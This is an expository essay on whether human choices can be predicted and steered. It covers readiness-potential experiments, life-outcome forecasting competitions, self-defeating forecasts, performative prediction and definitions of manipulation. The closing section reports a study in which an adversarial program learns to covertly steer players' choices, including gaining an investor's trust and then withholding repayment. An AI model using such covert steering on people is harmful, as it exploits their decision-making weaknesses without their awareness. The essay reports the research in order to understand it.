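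On this account, the brain commits to moving only when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press. People report the urge at roughly the same time, so Libet's gap mostly disappears. The same backward selection affects Fried's recordings, since all of them ended in a movement. Schurger and colleagues said they had shown only that the readiness potential *could* reflect spontaneous activity.

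Later work supports part of the model and complicates the rest. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) found that brain signals became more alike from trial to trial before people acted on their own initiative than before they acted on instruction. The model could match this only if the noise shrank before a self-initiated action, which suggests some consistent preparation. In a 2025 experiment, *Probing for intentions*, researchers interrupted people and asked whether they were preparing to move. Their answers were informative, but the readiness potential before the interruption was no larger when they said yes than when they said no. If the readiness potential began with an unconscious decision to move, it should have been larger when they said yes. Noise in EEG can hide a small difference, but simulations in the same study also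 favoured random accumulation.

Schurger's model covers when people move, while Soon's result concerns which button they press, but the two are fairly easy to reconcile. Schurger and colleagues suggest that someone who is both hungry and thirsty may reach for a muffin or a coffee partly because of a random fluctuation. A similar fluctuation that slightly favoured the left button several seconds beforehand would produce about the accuracy that Soon and colleagues found.

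### Cancelling a movement

If the early signal were a finished decision, people should be unable to stop once it had started. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a game that Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used to test this in 2016. Players earned points by pressing a floor button with one foot before a light turned red. At first the light changed at random. Then a computer trained on each player's readiness potentials turned the light red when it detected signs of a coming press.

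Players could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to start. If the light came later, they could not help moving. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, an account from the group behind the experiment, adds that this point of no return probably varies from trial to trial. It therefore advises against letting a machine trigger any critical action from such signals, since acting early takes away the person's chance to reconsider.

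Libet had hoped that a conscious veto would leave room for free will. The game doesn't settle whether it does, because the players stopped in response to a light. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) let people choose for themselves whether to respond quickly or hold back. Earlier brain activity predicted the choice to hold back, so a veto has precursors in the brain too. In practice, a prediction of behaviour based on a correct reading half a second ahead can still be wrong, because the person may stop.

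### Choices with something at stake

The researchers designed the tasks so that nobody would have a reason to prefer the left button, and Libet told students to let the urge "appear on its own". Why Evolution Is True's *The "free will" experiment* (2010) quotes Haynes as saying that choosing a house or a job is hard to study in a scanner.

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared the two kinds of choice directly by having people choose between non-profit organisations. In some trials the choice affected which organisation would get a $1,000 donation, and in others it made no difference to the money. The usual readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices but was absent before the ones that mattered. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a more recent review of this work, treats the finding as tentative, but one would expect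 it if random fluctuation settles a choice only when reasons don't.

*To jump or not to jump* reports that bungee jumpers show similar readiness potentials before jumps of 192 metres and one metre. This seems to suggest that readiness potentials also precede important decisions, but a person standing on the platform with the cord attached has probably already decided to jump and only has to choose when. *The performance of mind* (2026) makes the same point about Libet's students, who had consciously agreed to move before any readiness potential began and were late only in becoming aware of the exact timing.

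However, reasoned action shares brain areas with simpler action. In *Voluntary action as problem-solving* (2025), 26 people worked out their own moves in a puzzle while in a scanner, and the active areas overlapped with those seen in simple tasks such as pressing a button. This leaves open the possibility that better recordings will one day detect a weighed decision as it forms, but the overlap does not show which solution a person is about to choose, or why.

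So far, the experiments support the claim that in simple choices, brain activity can favour one option before the person is aware of choosing. Harari's argument requires much more than that. A scanner that detected such activity in Anna on her way to the kiosk might predict her choice slightly better than chance, but the activity would look the same whether she wanted a cigarette or had promised to pick up a packet for a friend.

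## How much of a life can be forecast

The brain experiments covered a few seconds before a button press. The choices that Harari expects people to hand over to algorithms, such as what to study and whom to marry, play out over years. Much can happen in that time that doesn't depend on the state of the chooser's brain today.

A person's life is a *complex system*, meaning that many causes act on it at once and change one another's effects. Suppose Anna's employer moves her to the night shift. Whether she smokes more may depend on whether her new colleagues smoke, and she may have those colleagues only because someone else caught a cold the week the manager drew up the rota. Small differences like this can grow, and many begin in other people's lives, where no sensor on Anna would detect them. Chance also matters. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues,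 2026), a review of research on the subject, describes a growing recognition among sociological theorists that luck may play a substantial role in what people achieve.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a competition that tested how well anyone could forecast the lives of individual families. The data came from an American study of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine through interviews with parents, teachers and children, psychological tests and home visits.

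The competitors had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), whether the household had experienced material hardship or eviction, and whether a parent had been laid off or had enrolled in job training. They received the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the others. 160 teams submitted valid entries.

The organisers scored each entry by R², often called the share of variance explained:

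R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared error fell by a fifth, so the typical error for grades was still √0.8, or about 89%, of what it would have been if the team had guessed the average grade for every child.

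The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. They all tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those with children whose grades were unusually high or low, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much with the same data.

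Perhaps the organisers happened to pick six difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, went back to the same study and tried 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for the median outcome the winning model beat a model with a single variable by only 0.01. A few outcomes were much easier, including household income (0.53), whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). For height, though, two facts did nearly all the work: the child's sex and how tall the child had been for his or her age at nine. (These figures come from half of the families, because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check.)

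### Three sources of error

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best algorithm's predictions. These cases make it possible to separate errors due to missing data, errors due to a poor model, and errors that no data available at the time could have prevented.

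Missing data explains why the algorithm underestimated the grades of a girl the researchers call Lola. It predicted an average of 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and she reported 3.75. Her mother had dabbled in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents' address let her enrol in a better school. The data did not include this help. In another case, the survey included the right question but too few possible answers. Hennessey, at nine, chose the lowest option, saying she was "not very close" to her mother, but the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

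A poor model makes mistakes even when the data contain the relevant information. Suppose children do best with a moderate amount of help with homework, and worse with none or with a parent who does it for them. A model that can only fit a straight line will miss this pattern, however many families it learns from. A more flexible model could fit the curve but would require more examples. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Asking each family more questions can therefore reduce errors due to missing information while making it harder to learn how the answers relate to the outcome.

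Other errors come from events that happen after the data were collected. Bella's father died unexpectedly when she was between 9 and 15, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to fail at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. His mother then banned the basement, and he went back to getting As.

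Lundberg and colleagues call the error caused by missing data and later events *irreducible error*, because no better algorithm could remove it using the same data. The name can mislead. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that progress in research keeps eliminating supposedly irreducible error, and quotes the mathematician Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and for which nothing would be uncertain. If Bella's father had an undiagnosed heart condition, for instance, a scan when she was nine might have shown it. The competition therefore measured how well lives could be predicted from one set of data, and Harari argues that there will soon be far more data.

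### Whole populations on record

Researchers can test how much of a life can be forecast in Denmark and the Netherlands, which keep detailed records of everyone who lives there. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, turned Danish records of health, work and income into sequences of artificial words, one sequence per person. They trained a model called life2vec on these sequences, much as engineers train a language model on sentences. The model used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would survive the next four years.

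When predicting who would die, life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was 11% better than the other methods, which ranged from life tables to older neural networks. Savcisens and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions about individuals are possible, but 0.41 is a long way from 1, and dying is mostly not a choice. They also tried to predict people's answers to four questions about personality. In an earlier version of the paper, Savcisens and colleagues (2023) report that life2vec did significantly better than an older type of network on two of the four.

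Having a child is much closer to the kind of decision Harari has in mind. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the PreFer challenge, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used answers from a long-running survey, and others used the national registers.

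| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| People it could learn from | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of new parents it identified (recall) | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child (precision) | 91% | 55% |
| F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Births were more common in the survey sample, which made a high score easier to get. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey model still scored 0.63, so the register model gained no advantage from having data on four thousand times as many people. Its performance barely improved after the first 100,000 people. One team adapted life2vec to the Dutch registers and another fine-tuned a large language model on them. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner, which used a well-established method based on decision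 trees. But *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks.

Unlike the registers, the survey asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A simple model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and 62% of the survey entries failed to beat it. Two of the strongest models performed substantially worse when the researchers removed people's intentions. These results count against the idea that an outside system with enough data will predict a person's choices better than she can. The registers went back to the mid-1990s and covered things that few people could recall about their own lives, but this did not make up for the lack of stated intentions. The best survey model did beat the one that used intentions alone, so people's other answers also improved the predictions.

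Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from the biology of reproduction. They simulated a population in which everyone's intentions were fixed and known, but couples conceived in a random month, and some pregnancies and some contraception failed. A model with all the relevant facts about the simulated survey group would score 0.94 if 1% of births came from failed contraception and 0.86 if 17% did. The best real model scored 0.76, so this kind of chance explains only part of the gap between that and a perfect score. The simulation also shows how a model can correctly infer a couple's decision to have a child and still get the outcome wrong, because the couple never conceives.

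### Why daily routines are easier

Other research seems to show that people are extremely predictable. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu et al., 2010) studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people, locating each person roughly by the nearest phone mast. It estimated that the right algorithm could predict a typical person's location in a given hour up to 93% of the time. Northeastern University's press release was headlined *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010).

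The 93% is a ceiling that Song and colleagues calculated, and no algorithm had achieved it. They first estimated each person's *entropy*, S, the average uncertainty about where the person will be in the next hour, given everywhere he or she has been. For a typical user it was 0.8 bits, slightly less than the uncertainty of a coin toss. The highest possible accuracy, P, for someone who moves among N places then follows from this equation:

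S = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) + (1 − P) log₂(N − 1)

With 64 places and P = 0.93, the right-hand side is about 0.37 + 0.42 = 0.79, close to the measured 0.8. The simplest actual rule, which guesses that the person is where they usually are at that hour of the week, was right about 70% of the time. A later smartphone study, *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life*, reached 78% accuracy with the best of four methods.

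These results are compatible with the failures in the Fragile Families Challenge because the tasks are different. Someone guessing where Anna will be at 3 a.m. next Tuesday can use records of many earlier nights, most of which she spent in the same bed. Night is also probably the easiest time to predict her location, since Song's users were in their usual place about 90% of the time at night and much less often around lunch and at the end of the working day. Predicting a nine-year-old's grades at 15 is harder because there is no earlier record of that child at 15, and a parent may die in the intervening six years. Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to be easier when the forecast covers a very short time or when the outcome closely follows its own past value. Locations usually meet both conditions, and height meets the second.

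A model can also look more insightful than it is when it predicts something that persists. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. It can't fall as citations accumulate, so this year's value is a good guide to next year's. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) calls this "illusory predictability", because the model has not identified who will do good work in future.

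### Chaos and computational irreducibility

Some critics think that there are reasons in principle why no amount of data could be enough. One such argument comes from *chaos*, in which a system follows exact rules but small differences grow so fast that long forecasts fail. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Suppose the true starting value is 0.301 but someone measures it as 0.302:

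| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.416 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.264 | 0.328 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.056 | 0.312 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.112 | 0.624 | 0.512 |

After nine steps the error is more than half of the range, so the forecast is useless. A measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about ten useful steps, because the error doubles at each step and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

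But the forecast was good for the first few steps, and even after that we can still give the odds. For almost any starting value, the numbers are spread evenly over the range in the long run, so a bet that the value will be below 0.9 wins 90% of the time, however far ahead it is. Forecasts of human lives can work the same way. According to N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, average age at death differs by roughly three years between social groups, while ages at death within each group spread over more than 25 years. A pension fund can use the three-year difference even though nobody can tell a particular member when she will die. It is also unclear how chaotic lives are. Charles's term in the basement had a large effect on his grades, but the effect disappeared once he moved back upstairs, whereas in a chaotic system it would have kept growing.

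The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a different argument, that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn the result is to go through every step. Other processes have shortcuts. For example, you can find the day of the week 1,000 days from now by dividing 1,000 by 7 and counting forward the remainder, 6. Wolfram's standard example of an irreducible process, Rule 30, starts with one black cell in a white row and produces each new row from the last by a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. The middle column looks random, and Wolfram conjectures that finding its millionth cell takes about as much work as running the pattern that far.

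If human decisions are like this, no formula will give the choice Anna makes ten years from now. A fast enough computer could still run the steps before she does, but it would need the exact starting states of Anna and everyone who will affect her, and her reaction if anyone told her the result. Irreducible processes can also have predictable features. In Rule 30, the outermost cell on each side is black in every row, so we know its colour in row one million without running the pattern.

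Neither argument rules out short-range prediction or good probability estimates over a longer period, and Harari's claim requires nothing more. Researchers would have to measure whether an algorithm can forecast a marriage or a degree better than the person herself. In the closest test so far, PreFer, the best forecasts still relied heavily on people's stated intentions.

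## When a person learns what has been predicted

In the forecasting competitions, nobody told the families what the models predicted about them, so the forecasts couldn't affect the results. But in the red-light game, players who saw the light in time could make the computer's forecast false. Any predictive model of choice may have the same problem once people learn what it predicts.

People's reactions to a forecast can make it false (a *self-defeating* forecast) or true (a *self-fulfilling* one). For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. People can also react to a forecast without being told it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a man's driving record and immediately turns him down. The man can see that the agent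 expects him to have another serious accident, so he may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

### A chooser who wants the forecast to be wrong

Scriven's main argument is about a contrarian, someone who cares more about proving a forecaster wrong than about anything else that depends on the choice. Suppose an app predicts whether Anna will buy cigarettes tomorrow. On some scale, buying is worth 10 to her and not buying is worth 6. She is a contrarian if proving the app wrong is worth more than 4 to her, because she will then give up the option she likes better if the app predicts she will choose it.

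Scriven argues that no forecaster can predict a contrarian who knows as much as the forecaster does:

1. The forecaster predicts only what his information about Anna supports.
2. Anna has the same information, and enough time to work out which forecast it supports.
3. She can take either option, and she will take the one that the forecaster does not expect.
4. If the information supports the forecast that she will buy, she works this out and doesn't buy. If it supports the forecast that she won't, she buys.
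5. The information therefore supports either a false forecast or no forecast at all.

The forecaster gains nothing by keeping his forecast secret, since Anna can reproduce it. Reversing his forecast doesn't help either, because she will work out the reversed forecast and do the opposite. A bystander could do better by betting against the forecaster, unless Anna wants to prove the bystander wrong too. If she has only two options and their predictions differ, she can't prove both of them wrong.

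Scriven uses an experiment on himself to answer the objection that Anna could not defy a forecaster who knew everything about her. A forecaster guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching the one an all-knowing forecaster would have made. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is only 1 in 1,024.

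He thinks a contrarian's choices can in principle be fully explained afterwards, and that a contrary computer would be just as hard to predict, so he doesn't conclude that the choices have no causes.

### What each side can compute

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found an unstated premise in this argument, that Anna and the forecaster can both finish their calculations. To work out what Anna will do, the forecaster has to account for her attempt to work out what he will predict. Suppose each needs one more step than the other uses. If Anna can manage 1,000 steps, the forecaster needs 1,001, but then she needs 1,002. With a faster computer, either of them could finish, but not both.

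Scriven's argument works only if both the forecaster and Anna finish their calculations. If the forecaster runs out of time, his failure shows only that he needed a better computer. If Anna runs out of time, she doesn't know which prediction to defy, and the forecast may well be right. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any forecaster there could be a contrarian who escapes him. But Scriven wanted to show that a contrarian could escape every possible forecaster, and they see no reason to believe that. Giving Anna unlimited time doesn't help, because the forecaster could have unlimited time too, and then both might calculate forever.

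This is a good reply to the claim about secret forecasts, but it doesn't apply once the app displays its forecast on Anna's phone. She then has nothing to calculate, because she just reads the forecast and does the opposite, however powerful the app's computer is.

A lamp can do the same thing. Suppose a screen shows 1 to predict that a lamp will be on a second later, or 0 to predict that it will be off. The wiring turns the lamp on when the screen shows 0 and off when it shows 1. A correct forecast requires

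lamp = screen

while the wiring guarantees

lamp = 1 − screen

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies both equations, and more data about the wiring would not change this. Yet nothing in the room is random. Someone outside who knows how the screen and the wiring work can write "screen 0, lamp on" in a notebook and be right, because the notebook has no effect on the lamp.

So even if physical laws fix everything that happens, this guarantees a correct forecast only to someone whose forecast does not influence the events. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) holds that the puzzle has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable, and the notebook shows why someone might think so.

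The distinction matters for Harari's forecast, though. A company that quietly records its guesses about Anna is in roughly the same position as the person with the notebook. But the algorithms he has in mind would also give advice, which they can't do without telling people something, so their forecasts would influence what people do.

### Porridge or prunes

Most people are not contrarians, and many would happily do what an app predicts. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that even their choices remain open to them in an important sense. He published a well-known version of the argument in the journal *Mind* in 1960, and his paper *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* applies it to someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast.

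MacKay imagines an observer who knows every detail of a person's brain and everything that could influence it before breakfast. If the brain works deterministically, the observer can correctly predict that she will choose porridge, as long as he doesn't tell her. But he can't present the prediction to her as a settled fact, because he based it on the state of her brain before she read the prediction. Reading it changes her brain and gives her a new opportunity to make up her mind.

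MacKay's test for whether a choice is inevitable for the chooser is whether there is a complete forecast of it that she would be correct to believe and "in error to disbelieve" (MacKay 1986, *MacKay vs. Cramer*). Forecasts of eclipses meet a standard like this. MacKay (1970) points out in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* that anyone who accepts the astronomers' data and assumptions has to accept the date, whether they like it or not. A sneeze that has gone far enough is also inevitable, because hearing the forecast won't stop it. A choice of breakfast is not inevitable for the chooser, because the forecast assumed that she had not yet heard it.

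The observer could try to allow for the effect of his forecast on the person, and he might find one that will come true if she believes it. MacKay replied that she would be correct to believe this forecast but would not be wrong to disbelieve it, since her disbelief would make it false (Coghill, 2023, *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*).

Coghill objects that a person may not be able to disbelieve a prediction about herself. If someone with access to his brain predicted that he would have a full English breakfast without beans, he would believe it, because he would never have the beans. The example separates what a person would be correct to believe from what she is able to believe. MacKay shows that logic doesn't require her to accept the forecast, but he doesn't show that she is psychologically able to defy it.

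His argument is about how a person should take a forecast into account when deciding what to do, so it too puts no limit on how accurate a secret forecast can be. If the app shows Anna a forecast that she will buy cigarettes tomorrow, her past purchases are good evidence that it's right, but she still has to decide at the counter whether to buy them.

### Forecasts that come true in public

MacKay thought that an observer who tried to allow for the effects of his own forecast would be "logically chasing his own tail", because he would also have to allow for the effects of allowing for them. But two papers from 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, showed that in many cases a public forecast can take people's reactions into account and still be correct.

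Suppose turnout in an election will be 60% if nobody announces a forecast. Voters remember that turnout was 40% last time. If they hear a higher figure, some of them decide that their vote matters less and stay at home, so that turnout falls by a quarter of a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 40:

turnout = 60 − 0.25 × (forecast − 40)

A pollster who announces 60% will be wrong, because turnout will be 55%. If she announces 55% instead, turnout will be 56.25%. Announcing 56.25% would give about 55.9%. Each correction is a quarter of the size of the one before, so the figures settle down. She can also skip the corrections and look for the forecast that equals the turnout it produces, which mathematicians call a *fixed point*:

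forecast = 60 − 0.25 × (forecast − 40)
1.25 × forecast = 70
forecast = 56

If she announces 56%, turnout will be 60 − 0.25 × 16 = 56%.

Such a forecast exists whenever turnout responds *continuously*, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never causes a jump in turnout. Turnout can't be lower than the forecast if the pollster announces 0%, or higher if she announces 100%. So as the announced forecast rises from 0% to 100%, turnout must go from being at or above it to being at or below it, and without jumps the two must be equal at some point.

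Trial and error may not find that point. If each point of forecast above 40 lowered turnout by 1.5 points, the fixed point would be 48%. But a pollster who first announced 50% would see turnout of 45%. If she then announced 45%, turnout would be 52.5%, and if she announced 52.5%, it would be 41.25%, so her error would grow each time. To reach 48%, she would have to know how turnout responds to the forecast.

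Scriven pointed out that jumps may well occur in elections. Suppose a candidate will get 53% of the vote unless a forecast shows her winning, in which case she will lose 6 points because some supporters will desert her. She would get 47% after any forecast above 50% and 53% after any other, so no forecast would be right. If she would lose only 2 points, a forecast of 51% would come true.

### Odds for a contrarian

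Anna's response to a yes-or-no forecast has no fixed point, for the same reason as the lamp's. She does the opposite of whatever the app predicts, and the app can't announce a forecast between yes and no.

A probability forecast provides something in between. Suppose the app announces a chance of buying, and Anna lets a random device decide so that her real chance is the opposite:

chance of buying = 100% − forecast

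If the app announces 70%, she buys on 30% of such mornings. If it announces 50%, she buys on half of them and the forecast is correct. Scriven claimed that a contrarian could falsify forecasts of this kind too. Under his rule, when the forecaster predicts r% for a group containing half of the options, the contrarian chooses from that group (100 − r)% of the time, but Scriven overlooked the case where r is 50.

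A more determined contrarian, described in the online essay *Fixed points and free will*, picks one option for certain if the forecast is close to even odds and chooses at random otherwise. No forecast is right about her, but her rule requires her chance of picking that option to jump as the forecast changes, and the essay argues that physics as we understand it seems to exclude true jumps. Even an ordinary transistor, which textbooks often treat as simply on or off, responds continuously to the voltage that controls it. If Anna's brain also responds continuously, her chance of buying changes very steeply instead of jumping, and a correct forecast lies somewhere on the steep part.

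That is a weak success. To find the right number, the app would need an extremely precise measurement of how Anna reacts. In the simpler case, where the correct forecast is 50%, the app does no better than a coin toss. Before Anna saw its forecasts, the rule that she always buys was right 95% of the time.

### Accurate about the people it has changed

Companies usually update their models as new data come in, and those data increasingly include people's reactions to the models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this feedback. In one example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky. Higher interest makes the loan harder to repay, so the forecast helps to cause the defaults it predicts. This can happen even if the applicants don't know their scores, just as Scriven's driver didn't have to hear what the insurance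 agent thought.

For instance, suppose that 5% of a group of applicants would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that the bank raises the rate with the predicted risk:

percentage who default = 5 + 0.5 × forecast

The bank starts with a forecast of 5%, and 7.5% default. It updates the forecast to 7.5%, and 8.75% default. The forecasts approach 10%, where they stop changing because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this *performatively stable*, meaning that it has the lowest error on the behaviour that occurs while that same model is in use. In symbols, θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the way people behave when the bank uses those settings:

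θ_stable = the θ with the lowest average error on people drawn from D(θ_stable)

Repeated updating provably leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. This resembles the difference between the pollster whose corrections shrank and the one whose errors grew.

A bank that checked its forecast of 10% against the records would find it exactly right. But half of those defaults would not have happened at the lowest interest rate. The forecast is accurate for these applicants given how the bank treated them, but it is misleading about how risky they were when they applied.

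A company can sometimes reduce its prediction error by changing people's behavior further. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared difference between forecast and result is 0.09 at the stable forecast of 10%. If the bank predicted that nobody would default and charged everyone the lowest rate, 5% would default and the average would be 0.05. The second forecast gets the default rate wrong but has the smaller error because 95% of applicants now repay instead of 90%, so their outcomes vary less. Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish a stable model from a *performatively optimal* one, which has the lowest error once people's reactions to it are included.

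In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, two of the same researchers, later named the two ways of reducing a model's error. *Learning* means fitting the model better to people's behaviour, and *steering* means moving their behaviour to where the model predicts it better. Steering in this sense can happen without anyone intending it, much as a diagnosis can change the patient who receives it.

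In an extreme case, a model can forecast choices well without learning anything about the people who make them. Suppose an online bookshop sells two novels, and half of its customers would choose each one without prompting. For each customer, the shop's model picks one at random as its forecast, and the shop puts that book at the top of the page. If 80% of customers buy whichever book comes first, 80% of the forecasts are right. The shop could discover the reason by recording the forecast for some randomly chosen customers without letting it affect the page. The model would be right for only half of them.

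## From predicting a choice to steering it

The bookshop steered its customers without knowing anything about them. Harari's argument depends on a different claim, that someone who knows a person well enough to predict her choices can usually also manipulate her.

### A perfect forecaster who can't steer

Suppose Anna takes the bus to work on 95 mornings in 100 and cycles on the other five. She buys cigarettes every time she takes the bus and never when she cycles. A forecaster who learns each morning how she is travelling will always correctly predict whether she buys cigarettes. A friend who wants her to smoke less then asks the forecaster what would happen if she cycled every day.

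He can't tell from his records, because they fit at least two explanations. The kiosk beside the bus stop may tempt her, in which case cycling would keep her away from it. Or she may cycle only on mornings when she has already resolved not to smoke. If so, giving her a bicycle on any other morning would just mean she rode it to another shop.

| Explanation | Purchases in 100 mornings, as things stand | Purchases if someone made her cycle every morning |
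|---|---|---|
| The kiosk tempts her | 95 | 0 |
| Her resolution comes first | 95 | 95 |

Statisticians mark the difference with the word "do". The chance that Anna buys, given that she cycles, is zero under both explanations:

P(buys | cycles) = 0

The chance that she buys if someone makes her cycle depends on which explanation is right:

P(buys | do(cycles)) = 0 or 0.95

Another thousand mornings of the same records would not help the forecaster. He would have to intervene, for example by hiding her bus pass on mornings he picked at random. Likewise, to find out whether its advert works on the young man in Harari's story, Coca-Cola would have to show it to some men like him, chosen at random, show the others a different advert, and compare how many bottles each group buys.

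### What counts as manipulation

Harari uses "manipulate" for more or less any successful steering. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it more narrowly as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking herself what was affecting her decision.

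Persuasion, in their sense, gives a person reasons to consider, as when a doctor shows Anna a scan of her lungs. Coercion restricts her options until only one makes sense, as when her employer threatens to sack her if she smokes. In both cases she knows what the other person is doing. An app would be manipulating her if it waited for her wristband to register a craving and then showed her a cigarette advert without telling her why. Lying is a special case of manipulation, since it works by planting a false belief. By this definition, the bookshop doesn't manipulate anyone if nobody there meant its forecasts to sell books.

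Nudges, or small changes to how options are presented, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label informs people openly. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria relies on a habit that diners don't notice, so Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative, though they add that the benefit may justify it.

Some philosophers object that an open guilt trip is manipulative too. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to hide the influence, because once a person knows about an influence she can allow for it. That seems too optimistic about Anna, who may know exactly what a display of cigarettes is doing to her and still buy a packet. (Definitions that refer instead to what a person truly wants would need some way to find that out.)

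Predictive models could help a manipulator find people's weaknesses. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report about internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts. But detecting that a teenager feels useless is only decoding, and doesn't show which advert, if any, would change what she does next.

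### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested directly whether a model that predicts people's choices can be used to steer them. They went about it in three steps:

1. They trained a small neural network to predict people's choices in a game, using records of ordinary play.
2. They froze that network and had a second program, the adversary, practise on it. The adversary earned points whenever the network did what the researchers wanted.
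3. They let the trained adversary play against new people.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and each choice earned them either a smiley face worth one cent or a sad face. The adversary had to make them favour one square, the target. Before each choice it set which squares would pay, and over the whole game it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make the target pay more often.

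The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary tended to put rewards behind the target when a player was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when the player was unlikely to look there. Some simulated players tried the other square once, found nothing and went back to the target, and the adversary placed a reward behind the other square just after they had left.

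A good model of the player made a large difference. The researchers also trained an adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of on human data. This adversary got the algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data reached 76% against the same network.

The second game was a test of attention. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 turns. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary steered players without predicting each one individually, since it received no information about how they were playing. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, where people in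 general had made more mistakes.

In the third game, a human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could hand over any part of them. The experimenters tripled that amount and gave it to the adversary, which decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first to gain the investor's trust, then cut its repayments, and paid nothing in the last round. The same method can also be used to make results fairer. Another version was designed to make the two players' total earnings equal, and it left a smaller gap than random repayments did.

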